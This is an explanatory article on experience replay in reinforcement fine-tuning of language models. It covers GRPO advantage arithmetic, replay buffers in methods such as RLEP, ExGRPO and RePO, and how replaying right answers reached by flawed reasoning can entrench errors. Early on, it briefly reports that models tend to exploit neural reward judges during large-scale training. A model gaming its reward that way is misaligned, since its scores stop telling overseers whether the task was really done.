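# Experience replay in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models, and how replaying flawed solutions can entrench errors

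## How reinforcement fine-tuning works and what replay adds

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Most training runs then discard the attempts. Experience replay keeps some of them and trains on them again, so fewer new ones have to be generated. Several recent methods keep only successful attempts, but a model sometimes reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. In *ExGRPO*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) warned of a "snowball effect", in which repeated training on past successes, some of them flawed, leads to systematic errors.

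### The policy, the rollout and the reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a problem and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn from rewards, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the model as the policy, each token as an action, and the text so far as the situation in which the agent acts. One complete attempt, from the first token of reasoning to the final answer, is called a rollout or trajectory. Because the draws are random, the same model produces different rollouts for the same problem,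 some right and some wrong.

A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is not. DeepSeek required its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) to put answers to mathematics problems in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could find and verify them. It did not use a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks because it had observed that models tend to find ways to exploit such judges during large-scale training.

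The rule checks the final answer reliably but ignores the steps before it. Suppose the problem is to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms. One rollout divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4. Another strikes out the 6 in each number, which is invalid arithmetic, and also gets 1/4. Both earn a reward of 1. The second rollout is a flawed success, meaning that its final answer is right but at least one of its steps is invalid. Striking out the sixes in 36/64 gives 3/4, when the correct answer is 9/16.

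### One GRPO update

The most common way to update the model from these rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward, then compared each result with that prediction. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO saves the memory this network would need by comparing each rollout with others on the same problem instead.

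If two of eight rollouts on the fraction problem end in 1/4 and the other six end in something else, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each rollout its advantage, which is 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 for the two right rollouts and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for the six wrong ones. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of how much they differ within the group. When k of G rollouts are right and rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, a formula Bay and Yearick (2026) use throughout *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Here it is √12/8, or about 0.433, so the advantages become about +1.73 and −0.58. Zhan and colleagues follow a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division.

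The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly, making tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. In the basic method, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the invalid step of striking out the sixes has the same advantage as the valid step of dividing by 16.

How hard the push is depends on how rare success was in the group:

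| Right rollouts out of 8 | Right, mean subtracted | Wrong, mean subtracted | Right, after division | Wrong, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A lone success on a hard problem gets the largest push, whether it came from sound reasoning or luck. The update for the whole problem, however, is the sum of the pushes from all eight rollouts. Bay and Yearick prove that under standard GRPO the size of this update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, so it is largest when half the rollouts succeed.

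When a group's rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group does not change the model. If a model solves a problem with probability p, eight independent rollouts all have the same outcome with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1 per cent for a problem the model solves half the time and about 66 per cent for one it solves one time in twenty. Using logged solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight are all correct or all incorrect. *DAPO* (2025), a training system built on GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This restores the training signal but requires more rollouts, and the number of all-correct groups grows as the model improves.

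### Current and old rollouts

Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from an older or different one. All replay is off-policy in this sense, because the model learns from rollouts it produced earlier, perhaps 200 updates ago. GRPO can blur the distinction slightly by making several small updates on one batch. By the second update, the rollouts already come from a slightly older model. Yang and colleagues still class this as on-policy because the model changes little within a single batch.

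Training usually corrects for the mismatch with an importance weight, which is the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If the older model gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the current model gives it 0.60, the weight is 1.2, so the token counts 20% more in the update. Without the weight, training would give too much influence to text that the old model wrote often and the current model would rarely write.

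Clipping limits how far a single batch can pull the model. It comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, the method from which GRPO descends. With the limit set at 0.2, a right rollout gives no further incentive to raise a token's probability once the token's weight passes 1.2, meaning it is 20 per cent more likely than when the old model wrote it. For wrong rollouts, the incentive to lower a token's probability ends once its weight falls below 0.8. In methods that keep clipping for stored data, this also limits how strongly replaying a success can reinforce it. However, the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive and not the probability ratio itself, and other rollouts can still carry the ratio past the limit.

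Two further quantities describe how certain the model is. One is policy entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a model that gives one of them 99 per cent has an entropy of 0.06. Low policy entropy means little exploration, and training can reduce it quickly. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. Once the rollouts in a group are nearly identical, they also tend to earn identical rewards, which brings back the problem of silent groups.

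Trajectory entropy is the model's average uncertainty over the tokens of a single rollout. If a rollout has three tokens with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, its trajectory entropy is 0.3. A model with high policy entropy can still produce individual rollouts with low trajectory entropy. Zhan and colleagues use trajectory entropy to choose which successful rollouts to replay. They describe it as an average over the model's choices, but their printed formula counts only the token the model picked at each position.

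### Replay before language models

Experience replay is much older than language models. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, trained a simulated agent to survive among food, obstacles and moving enemies. The standard algorithms of the time used each experience once and threw it away. Lin called this wasteful, since some experiences are rare and others, such as those involving damage, are harmful to acquire. In Lin's scheme, each experience records a single step: the situation, the action, the resulting situation and the reward. The agent stores these records and presents them to the learning algorithm again.

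Lin also saw that replay could go wrong, so the agent was to replay only actions that its current policy would still plausibly take. In the experiments, some methods needed this rule more than others. One of Lin's two basic methods learned how good a situation is *under the current policy*, and it worked best when the agent skipped every stored action with a current probability below 0.2. The other, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action in each situation. It worked about equally well with thresholds from 0.001 to 0.1 and did worse only when there was no threshold.

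Lin also warns against replaying a lucky outcome too often, a problem similar to that of flawed successes. Suppose an action brings a heavy penalty 80 per cent of the time and no penalty the other 20 per cent. If the agent has just escaped the penalty and trains on that one experience many times, it will come to treat the action as harmless. The record is accurate, but the repetition gives the lucky outcome more weight than its frequency justifies.

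Replay became famous through deep Q-networks, which combined Q-learning with large neural networks. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such networks to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. They stored the most recent million frames and drew random samples from them for each update. They gave three reasons for using replay: each step could serve in many updates, random draws broke up the strong similarity between consecutive frames, and averaging over many past versions of the policy damped feedback loops. Without replay, a network that currently favours moving left gets new data mostly from the left side of the screen and can get stuck with a poor strategy. A larger study followed in 2015. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that the method beat earlier machine learning methods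 on 43 of 49 games and that switching replay off caused "a severe deterioration in performance".

Random sampling replays uninformative steps as often as informative ones. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) replayed surprising steps more often, measuring surprise as the gap between the value the network predicted and the value the recorded step implied. Their version outperformed uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. They noted that always replaying the most surprising steps concentrates training on a small part of the memory and is sensitive to noise, since a chance reward can make a step seem more informative than it is. They therefore kept some randomness in the draw and scaled down the updates from frequently drawn steps. They called the scaling factors importance weights too, but these correct for how often a step is drawn, not for changes in the policy.

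Recent algorithms for controlling simulated bodies often still replay past steps uniformly at random instead of prioritising some of them, according to *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's experiments, favouring recent steps helped mainly when the program replayed each step only a few times.

### Why language-model training mostly dropped replay

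Q-learning can use old records because its updates don't depend on which policy chose an action or how likely that action was. To update an action's value, it adds the recorded reward to the best value now available from the recorded next situation. If moving left in a certain frame of a game lost a life last week, it would lose a life today, so the record stays accurate as long as the rules of the game don't change. Even so, Yang and colleagues point out that value estimates can diverge when training combines off-policy data, such as these old records, with neural networks and estimates built on other estimates.

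GRPO learns no such values. It adjusts the probability of whole sampled texts based on how well each one scored compared with the model's performance at the time. Both that baseline and the texts' probabilities go out of date as the model trains. A correct rollout from a group with two successes in eight has an advantage of +0.75, but once the model solves the same problem seven times in eight, a new success has an advantage of only +0.125. Small changes in token probabilities also compound over a long text. If the current model makes each token in a 1,000-token rollout just 1 per cent more likely than the old model did, the probability of the whole text rises about 21,000-fold. GRPO weights each token separately, which keeps the numbers manageable but only partly corrects the mismatch.

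Early evidence also favoured fresh data. *DeepSeekMath* compared training a small model on correct answers sampled from its initial version with training it on correct answers sampled from the current version as it changed. The two methods did about equally well early on, but training on fresh answers did clearly better later. This comparison is extreme because the old answers were never refreshed, and a store of recent rollouts would fall between the two. In its main run, *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per problem and made one update on each batch before sampling again.

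Language models also had less need for replay than robots did. A robot can wear out or fall over while it gathers experience, but a language model can attempt the same problem again at any time, so Yang and colleagues describe fresh rollouts as relatively easy to generate. They conclude that reinforcement learning for language models is "almost entirely on-policy".

The argument that fresh rollouts are quick to generate has weakened as rollouts have grown longer. Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *ReFlow* that generating rollouts takes around 80 per cent of training time. Many systems already save time by generating rollouts and training simultaneously, so the model learns from slightly old rollouts anyway. Replay goes further by deliberately reusing rollouts, and it is easy to do badly. When Tian and colleagues reused a fixed fraction of the previous step's rollouts, the model learned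 more slowly and ended up worse. When they carefully controlled which rollouts were reused and how old they could be, their system processed training data up to 2.06 times as fast as existing ones, with comparable or better final performance. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, attribute the failures of simple replay to how quickly a language model changes with each update. However, *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with fewer samples. Fresh data are therefore not strictly required, but the training method has to suit the old data.

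The new replay methods also differ from the Atari ones in what they keep. The memory that Mnih and colleagues used held every recent step, good or bad, and needed that breadth to damp feedback loops. The buffer that Zhan and colleagues use stores only rollouts that passed the answer check. In the fraction example, it would store the rollout that divided by 16 and the one that struck out the sixes, but not the six with wrong answers.

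## What is stored and how it enters training

Replay methods differ in what they store, such as a buffer of correct answers, where that material comes from, and when it returns to training. These choices affect how strongly a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning can shape the model, and whether such solutions can accumulate at all.

### Three choices in a replay method

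*Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the fullest record, storing each question with its whole group of rollouts, right and wrong, and their advantages from the time of sampling. Yoo and colleagues store single rollouts and favour those with large advantages, positive or negative. *RLEP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) keeps only successful rollouts, as do Zhan and colleagues. *RPO* (2026) reuses just the opening of a stored response and has the model write the rest, so an error in the opening could carry over into every rollout that starts from it. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) stores only the question.

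Most buffers fill during the run that uses them. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025), several copies of the model write rollouts into a shared buffer while a separate processor trains on them. Other methods reuse rollouts from an earlier run. RLEP draws on a pool of that run's correct answers, and Replay-GRPO, from *Learning to Adjudicate* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to online shopping. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) replays an earlier run's entire archive, including wrong answers, in the original order. The rollouts can also come from a stronger model, as in LUFFY, which Yang and colleagues survey.

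The snowball effect depends on where the stored solutions come from, because it requires new flawed successes to enter the buffer. A pool from an earlier run can pass its errors on to the model, but it does not grow while the model trains. The effect could then occur only across runs, if someone collected a second pool from the retrained model.

The timing of replay varies just as much. RLEP replays at every step, as does the algorithm in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), which gives successes from the same run a fixed weight in each update. Yang and colleagues describe how ARPO, a method for agents that operate graphical interfaces, inserts a stored success only when every fresh rollout scores zero. *RePO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) begins replay only in the last of three passes through the training questions. The shortest delay is in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a system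 for planning and scheduling problems, which trains on the same batch up to four times and re-estimates the baseline as the model changes. Reusing batches this way required 75 per cent fewer new rollouts for the same number of updates, with equal or slightly better accuracy.

| Method | What it keeps | Where it comes from | When it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLEP (Zhang and colleagues) | Right answers | An earlier run | Every step |
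| Replay-GRPO (Shu and colleagues) | Right answers, at most 8 per input | An earlier run | Every step |
| RePO (Li and colleagues) | All rollouts | The same run | Only in the last of three passes |
| Rollout replay (Sun and colleagues) | Whole groups with mixed results | The same run | Within a few steps |
| Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (Bartoldson and colleagues) | All rollouts | Parallel copies of the model | Continuously |
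| Prompt Replay (Baroian and Berger) | Questions | The same run | After at least 10 steps |

### RLEP: a second run with the first run's successes

Zhang and colleagues at the technology company Kuaishou first trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 400 steps with a tuned version of DAPO. The trained model then wrote 64 solutions to each question. If at least two solutions to a question had the right final answer, the researchers added those solutions to a pool.

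The second run started again from the original model. At each step, every question had 16 fresh rollouts plus 2 drawn at random from the pool, a replay share of 11 per cent. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, this run matched the baseline's peak at step 135, while the baseline needed 380 steps. On AIME 2025 it passed the baseline's best score after only 50 steps. It also finished higher:

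| Test | Baseline | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 77.0% | 82.2% |

The comparison of 135 steps with 380 leaves out the first run. The faster run can begin only after 400 steps of training and the generation of 64 solutions per question, so the method saves computation only if the first run already exists or several later runs share its pool. The gains in final accuracy are also small in absolute terms. Each AIME has 30 problems, so 1.7 percentage points is about half a problem. The gain on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, is about two problems. The AIME scores are the highest points on each training curve, though Zhang and colleagues add that the rest of the curves support the same conclusion.

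RLEP checked only final answers, both when filling the pool and when testing the model. Its results are therefore evidence that replaying successes can raise accuracy, but not that the reasoning became sounder. Drawing 64 solutions also gives a model many chances to reach the right answer by luck. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but its faulty reasoning reaches the right answer one time in twenty. In 64 attempts, it will produce about three flawed successes on average, and it has an 84 per cent chance of producing at least two, which is enough for the question to enter the pool. Every solution stored for that question would then be unsound.

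### When every fresh attempt fails

Replay has its largest effect on questions the model cannot yet solve. A model that solves a question one time in fifty will fail all 16 attempts 72 per cent of the time, and when it does, the question has no effect on the model.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked such questions across checkpoints of two GRPO variants. The larger their share, the worse the model performed, with a correlation of −0.86. Some correlation is inevitable because a weaker model fails more questions, so the figure does not show how much a method would gain by rescuing them.

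RLEP rescues them by calculating advantages over fresh and stored rollouts together. With 16 failures and 2 replayed successes, the mean reward is 2/18, or 0.111, and the standard deviation is √(2 × 16)/18, or 0.314. The advantages are:

- for each stored success, (1 − 0.111)/0.314 = +2.83
- for each fresh failure, (0 − 0.111)/0.314 = −0.35

Training on this question now changes the model, but everything the model learns from it depends on the two stored solutions. Training makes only those two more likely, and the failures have a negative advantage only because the stored successes raised the average reward. If a stored solution reaches 1/4 by striking out the sixes, that step gets the full advantage of +2.83, while a fresh rollout that reasons soundly but makes a mistake in its last line gets −0.35.

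Dividing by the standard deviation makes this push large. As *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out, when a fraction p of the group is right, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as successes become rarer. Without the division, the stored successes would have an advantage of +0.89 and the failures −0.11, so the stored texts would still be the only ones that training reinforces.

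The same calculation shows how the influence of the stored texts fades as the model improves. The last column gives their part of the total upward push, assuming that all the texts are equally long:

| Fresh successes out of 16 | Advantage of a success, fresh rollouts only | Advantage with two replayed successes | Stored texts' part of the upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +2.83 | 100% |
| 1 | +3.87 | +2.24 | 67% |
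| 4 | +1.73 | +1.41 | 33% |
| 8 | +1.00 | +0.89 | 20% |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | – |

The replay share is 11 per cent in every row, so it greatly understates the influence of stored texts on hard questions. Replay also weakens the training signal from new solutions. When one fresh rollout solves the problem, replay lowers its advantage from +3.87 to +2.24, and the old solutions still receive two thirds of the total positive advantage.

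Methods such as ARPO, which replay stored text only when every new attempt at a question fails, always match the case in the top row. They don't use replay on easier questions, but when they do use it, training reinforces only the stored text.

### Replay-GRPO in online shopping

Shu and colleagues applied RLEP's method to judging how well a product fits a search query. Each query-product pair has one of seven labels, such as "substitute" or "brand mismatch". Three fixed copies of a language model write reports on the pair, and a fourth copy, called the Verifier, is trained to weigh the reports and choose the label.

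After an ordinary GRPO run, the trained Verifier made 16 attempts at each training example. Shu and colleagues kept the attempts that ended in exactly the right label, up to eight per example. They then restarted from the checkpoint before GRPO and trained with 8 fresh rollouts and 2 stored ones. They did not correct for the stored attempts having come from a different version of the model.

Accuracy rose from 82.75 to 83.34 per cent, or about 110 more correct answers on the 18,710 test pairs. The average score across the seven labels, which weights rare and common labels equally, rose from 76.5 to 77.7. Replay also beat a run with 16 fresh rollouts per example, so larger groups alone do not explain the gain. As with RLEP, that comparison does not count the compute used in the first run.

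The answer check is a weaker filter here than in mathematics. Random guessing among seven labels would produce two or three successes in 16 attempts on average. Shu and colleagues also score the reasoning, for instance on whether the explanation agrees with the label, and rank the successful attempts by total score. But the ranking removes successful attempts only when more than eight of the 16 succeed, so on hard examples, where luck plays a larger part, every success enters the pool.

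### Keeping the failures too

RePO stores every rollout, right or wrong. In the last of its three passes, it trains on eight fresh rollouts and eight stored ones for each question. On the small model Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 39.5 to 43.6. The share of training steps that changed the model rose from 31 to 46 per cent. Training took about 15 per cent longer because the stored rollouts were added to the fresh ones.

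Li and colleagues report their largest gain from replay, 18.4 points, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but it depends heavily on a weak baseline. The GRPO baseline scored 17.4, while a run without replay elsewhere in the paper scored 28.2. When they used Dr. GRPO both with and without replay, the baseline scored 30.9 and replay added only 1.3 points.

They also compared ways of choosing the old rollouts. On Qwen3-1.7B, choosing those with the highest rewards worked best, scoring 43.6, while choosing at random scored 35.4, below the 38.4 scored without replay. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the most recent rollouts worked best, and choosing by reward made almost no difference. Favouring past successes therefore does not reliably improve even final-answer scores.

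RePO also calculates advantages separately for fresh and stored rollouts. If all eight fresh rollouts fail, they have no effect, and the update comes entirely from the stored ones. If all eight stored rollouts are correct, they have no effect either. When Li and colleagues pooled the two sets, as RLEP does, the score on Qwen3-1.7B fell from 43.6 to 27.2, well below GRPO without replay. RLEP nevertheless improved on its baseline with pooled advantages. The difference may be because stored rollouts made up half of RePO's groups and only 11 per cent of RLEP's, but neither paper tests this.

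Sun and colleagues use replay to save time by generating only half of each batch and filling the rest with recent groups from the buffer. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong never enter the buffer, so this method does not help with questions on which every attempt fails. A flawed solution with a correct answer returns with the rest of its group, including the wrong answers, so the method does not single out successes for repetition. The buffer holds at most one full batch and discards the oldest groups first, so each rollout can be reused only within a few steps.

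Across six combinations of model and training data, Sun and colleagues' method took 23 to 62 per cent less training time than GRPO to match GRPO's final accuracy. Most of this saving came from a separate technique that predicts how hard each question is for the current model and favours those it would solve about half the time. The full method needed 13 to 57 per cent fewer steps, and each step took 11 to 13 per cent less time. In another test, on the smallest model, adding replay to this question selection cut training time by about 20 per cent without reducing accuracy.

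When the reward includes points for formatting, a buffer that stores whole groups can admit groups with no correct answer. In an example from *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), two answers to a geometry problem are both wrong, but one scores 0.1 for putting its answer in the right place and the other scores 0. Because the rewards differ, the group counts as informative and enters the buffer. Replaying it then reinforces the formatting without improving the answers. A buffer of whole groups therefore needs a check that at least one answer in each group is right.

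Bartoldson and colleagues go furthest in separating the writing of rollouts from training. The processors that write rollouts use slightly outdated copies of the model, which the system updates at intervals. For some questions, the training processor draws the newest rollouts. For the rest, it alternates between favouring high rewards and drawing evenly, because Bartoldson and colleagues expect that training on high-reward rollouts alone would make the model's responses less varied.

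Their training rule, trajectory balance, also differs from GRPO in how replay affects a response's probability. In GRPO, a successful response can gain probability each time it is replayed, within the limits of clipping. Trajectory balance instead sets a target probability for each response, proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. A sound solution and a flawed one with the same reward have the same factor, so if training reached the target exactly, the odds between them would be the same as in the starting model, however often either was replayed. Real training only approximates the target, and the rule does nothing to make the flawed solution less likely than the sound one.

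On a set of school mathematics problems, the system trained 1.5 times as fast as a baseline already optimised for speed, and its accuracy was 1.8 per cent higher. On a summarisation task it trained about five times as fast, but fresh data still mattered. A judge model preferred the system's summaries 67 per cent of the time when the newest rollouts were used for 40 per cent of the questions, and 82 per cent of the time when they were used for half. Raising the share to 60 per cent brought no further gain, with the system's summaries preferred 80 per cent of the time. The published version extends the tests to models of up to 7 billion parameters and reports speed-ups of four times or more.

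### Replaying only the question

Prompt Replay stores questions without their solutions. After each step, it adds the questions that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time to a buffer. It waits at least 10 steps before reusing a question, prioritises those with solve rates closest to 50 per cent, and reuses each up to 15 times. The current model writes 16 new solutions each time a question is reused, so training stays on-policy.

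The buffer cannot replay a flawed solution because every reuse of a question requires a full set of new rollouts. The model may still write the same flawed solution and earn a reward for it, but only as often as its current policy produces it. Generating new rollouts takes time, but the method saves time by spending fewer rollouts on questions that the model always fails.

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) also stores only questions, but selects those the model mostly fails. A question leaves the buffer once the model's average reward on it reaches a threshold, or earlier if the buffer is full.

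Baroian and Berger tested Prompt Replay on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, allowing the buffer to supply up to three quarters of each batch. Accuracy rose faster than the baseline's at first, then levelled off, and the baseline caught up. In two of the three comparisons they ran the baseline for longer, and it levelled off about 2 points higher. They suspect they reused questions too often and the model overfitted to a small set, but they lacked the computing power to test other settings thoroughly or repeat the runs. The early gain was largest on the Llama model, which failed more questions completely, so there were more wasted rollouts to avoid.

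In a side experiment, Baroian and Berger trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same 32 questions at every step. They expected it to overfit, but it did as well as or better than a run on all 13,000 questions. Earlier research had found that Qwen2.5 models can improve even with random rewards, so they discarded their tests on this model and warned against relying on the Qwen2.5 family alone. That warning applies to all of RLEP's results and many of those in the papers on RePO and rollout replay, which come from Qwen2.5 models. RePO's gain on Qwen3-1.7B and Replay-GRPO's on Qwen3-14B do not have this particular weakness.

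## Old data and training stability

Replay methods train the current model on text that an older version wrote, unless they store only questions. Staleness is how much the model has changed since then. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's report on training an agent to play the video game Dota 2, measures staleness by counting versions. Data generated by version N has a staleness of M − N when training reaches version M. In that work, about eight extra versions of delay slowed learning significantly. Counting versions is simple, but one large update can change a model more than several small ones, so two rollouts of the same age may not fit the current model equally well.

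### How a few rollouts come to dominate

Importance weights should correct for the mismatch, but they can become a problem themselves. A rollout's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 per token gives a weight of about 21,000, while a ratio of 0.99 gives about 0.00004. In a batch with one rollout of each kind, the first counts almost 500 million times as much as the second. In real rollouts, some tokens become more likely and others less, so the shifts partly cancel, but the spread of the weights still grows with length.

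Effective sample size expresses this spread as a number of rollouts. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Eight rollouts with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one has a weight of 20 and the other seven have weights of 0.5, the effective sample size is 23.5² / 401.75, or about 1.4, so the batch is hardly more informative than a single rollout. The variance of the update, meaning how much it varies from one random batch to the next, is roughly inversely proportional to the effective sample size.

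Long rollouts make the problem much worse. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a typical token has become about 5 per cent more or less likely. A batch of 256 rollouts then has an effective sample size of about 200 if each rollout has 100 tokens, but only about 21 if each has 1,000.

A falling effective sample size can be an early sign of collapse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Stable Asynchrony* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with rollouts up to 10 updates old. Capping the whole-rollout weights at 8 delayed collapse longer than any other cap or filter they tried, but the effective sample size still declined and then collapsed. The gap between the old and current models' probabilities rose sharply, and the training reward and test accuracy dropped sharply.

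Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO) makes smaller updates when the batch is less reliable. It calculates the effective sample size as a share of the batch, divides this by the share in on-policy training, and multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the result. If the share is normally 0.9 and falls to 0.1, the learning rate drops to a third of its usual value. VCPO also changes the baseline that training subtracts from each reward. Instead of a plain average, it uses an average in which rollouts with large importance weights and large gradients count most, because they add most to the variance.

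With these changes, training stayed stable on rollouts up to 128 updates old. On a longer task in which the model used tools, VCPO allowed a lag of two updates and matched the best accuracy of on-policy training in about 42 hours instead of 105. The order of events suggests that uneven weights caused the collapses, but this success does not prove it, because smaller updates stabilize most kinds of training.

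Zheng, Zhao and Chen argue in *Prosperity before Collapse* (2025) that stale data can be as informative as fresh data. If so, stale data harms training mainly through a few extreme importance weights. Their method, M2PO, leaves tokens out of the update until a measure of the weights' spread falls below a threshold.

GRPO's per-token weights and clipping avoid such extremes but bias the update, meaning that it differs from the on-policy update even when averaged over unlimited data.

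### What ExGRPO's theorem covers

Zhan and colleagues prove that replay with exact weights has no such bias. Let old(o) and now(o) be the probabilities that the old and current models write a text o, and let g(o) be that text's contribution to the update. If training draws texts from the old model and multiplies each contribution by now(o)/old(o), the average is

Σ old(o) × [now(o)/old(o)] × g(o) = Σ now(o) × g(o)

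The right-hand side is the average contribution of a fresh rollout. The result holds even though g(o) depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in the group, because the proof keeps those rollouts fixed. It requires that the old model could have written anything the current model can write. Zhan and colleagues state the reverse condition, but both hold because language models give every token some probability.

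The proof assumes that the replayed text is a random draw from the old model, but ExGRPO stores only successes and, for each question, replays the one with the lowest trajectory entropy. The weight corrects for how the model has changed since it wrote the text, but not for this selection.

The effect occurs even when the model has not changed and every weight is exactly 1. Suppose the model solves a question one time in eight. Eight fresh rollouts would contain one success on average, but ExGRPO combines seven fresh rollouts with one stored success, which makes 1.875 successes on average. For the stored success to stand in for a random draw, its weight would have to be multiplied by the old model's success rate, here 0.125. Even that would not be enough, because random draws would also include failures, and reweighting cannot make up for failures that the buffer never stores.

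The proof leaves out another dependence. The current model has already trained on the stored text at least once, so that training helped shape the probabilities that now determine the text's weight.

The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that replaying successes leaves the average direction of training unchanged. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's rollouts reach the right answer by sound reasoning and 10 per cent reach it by flawed reasoning. Sampling at random from the stored successes, instead of from all rollouts, raises the share of flawed successes from a tenth to a third.

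Zhan and colleagues also give an upper bound on the variance. In a group of K rollouts with one replayed, if no whole-rollout weight exceeds M, the variance is at most 2(M² + (K − 1)²)/K² times the mean square of one rollout's unweighted contribution. With eight rollouts, this factor is about 1.6 when M is 1 and about 14 million when M is 21,000. The bound is therefore useful only when the old and current models assign almost the same probability to the stored text. Zhan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and argue that choosing low-entropy rollouts helps keep M small.

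The algorithm Zhan and colleagues run departs from the theorem in another way. It weights tokens separately and replaces each weight w with w/(w + 0.1), which is always below 1 and helps to preserve variety. They acknowledge that this introduces bias.

Importance weights made a modest difference in the ExGRPO experiments. With them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3 per cent over six mathematics tests. Without them, it averaged 47.1 per cent, still above the 45.3 per cent from on-policy training. About four fifths of the 1.2-point gap comes from AIME 2024, where removing the weights lowered the score from 31.6 to 25.9 per cent, a difference of fewer than two of the test's 30 problems. On two of the other five tests, the version without weights did better.

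### Where replay steadied training

Replaying old data can also make training work when fresh data alone fails. Zhan and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.1 8B on mathematics problems that it could rarely solve. With on-policy training, the model earned too few rewards to learn from, and its policy entropy eventually rose so high that its choices were close to random. With replay, it trained repeatedly on its few early successes, and its rewards rose.

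They also continued the training of the LUFFY model, which had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average scores in per cent:

| Model | Training | Mathematics tests | Science and general knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | None | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | On-policy | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | With replay | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| LUFFY | No further training | 50.1 | 57.8 |
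| LUFFY | Further on-policy training | 48.7 | 60.7 |
| LUFFY | Further training with replay | 51.4 | 60.2 |

Much of the jump from 1.2 to 30.8 may come from the model giving readable answers more often, rather than from better knowledge or reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, mostly with four options, the untrained Llama model scored 0.2 per cent. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent, so the model must usually have failed to give an answer the scoring program could recognise. After training with replay, it scored 59.0 per cent. On GPQA, a harder test with four options, it still scored only 7.1 per cent. The gain in mathematics, from 3.4 to 6.1 per cent, is much smaller.

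Zhan and colleagues attribute the Llama result to replaying early "lucky hits". They use the same term for right answers reached by wrong reasoning when they describe the snowball effect. For most models, they delayed replay until the model solved 35 per cent of a batch, to keep poor early solutions out of training. They dropped this rule for Llama because on-policy training collapsed. The run that benefited most from replay therefore had less protection against flawed solutions, and it was scored only on its final answers.

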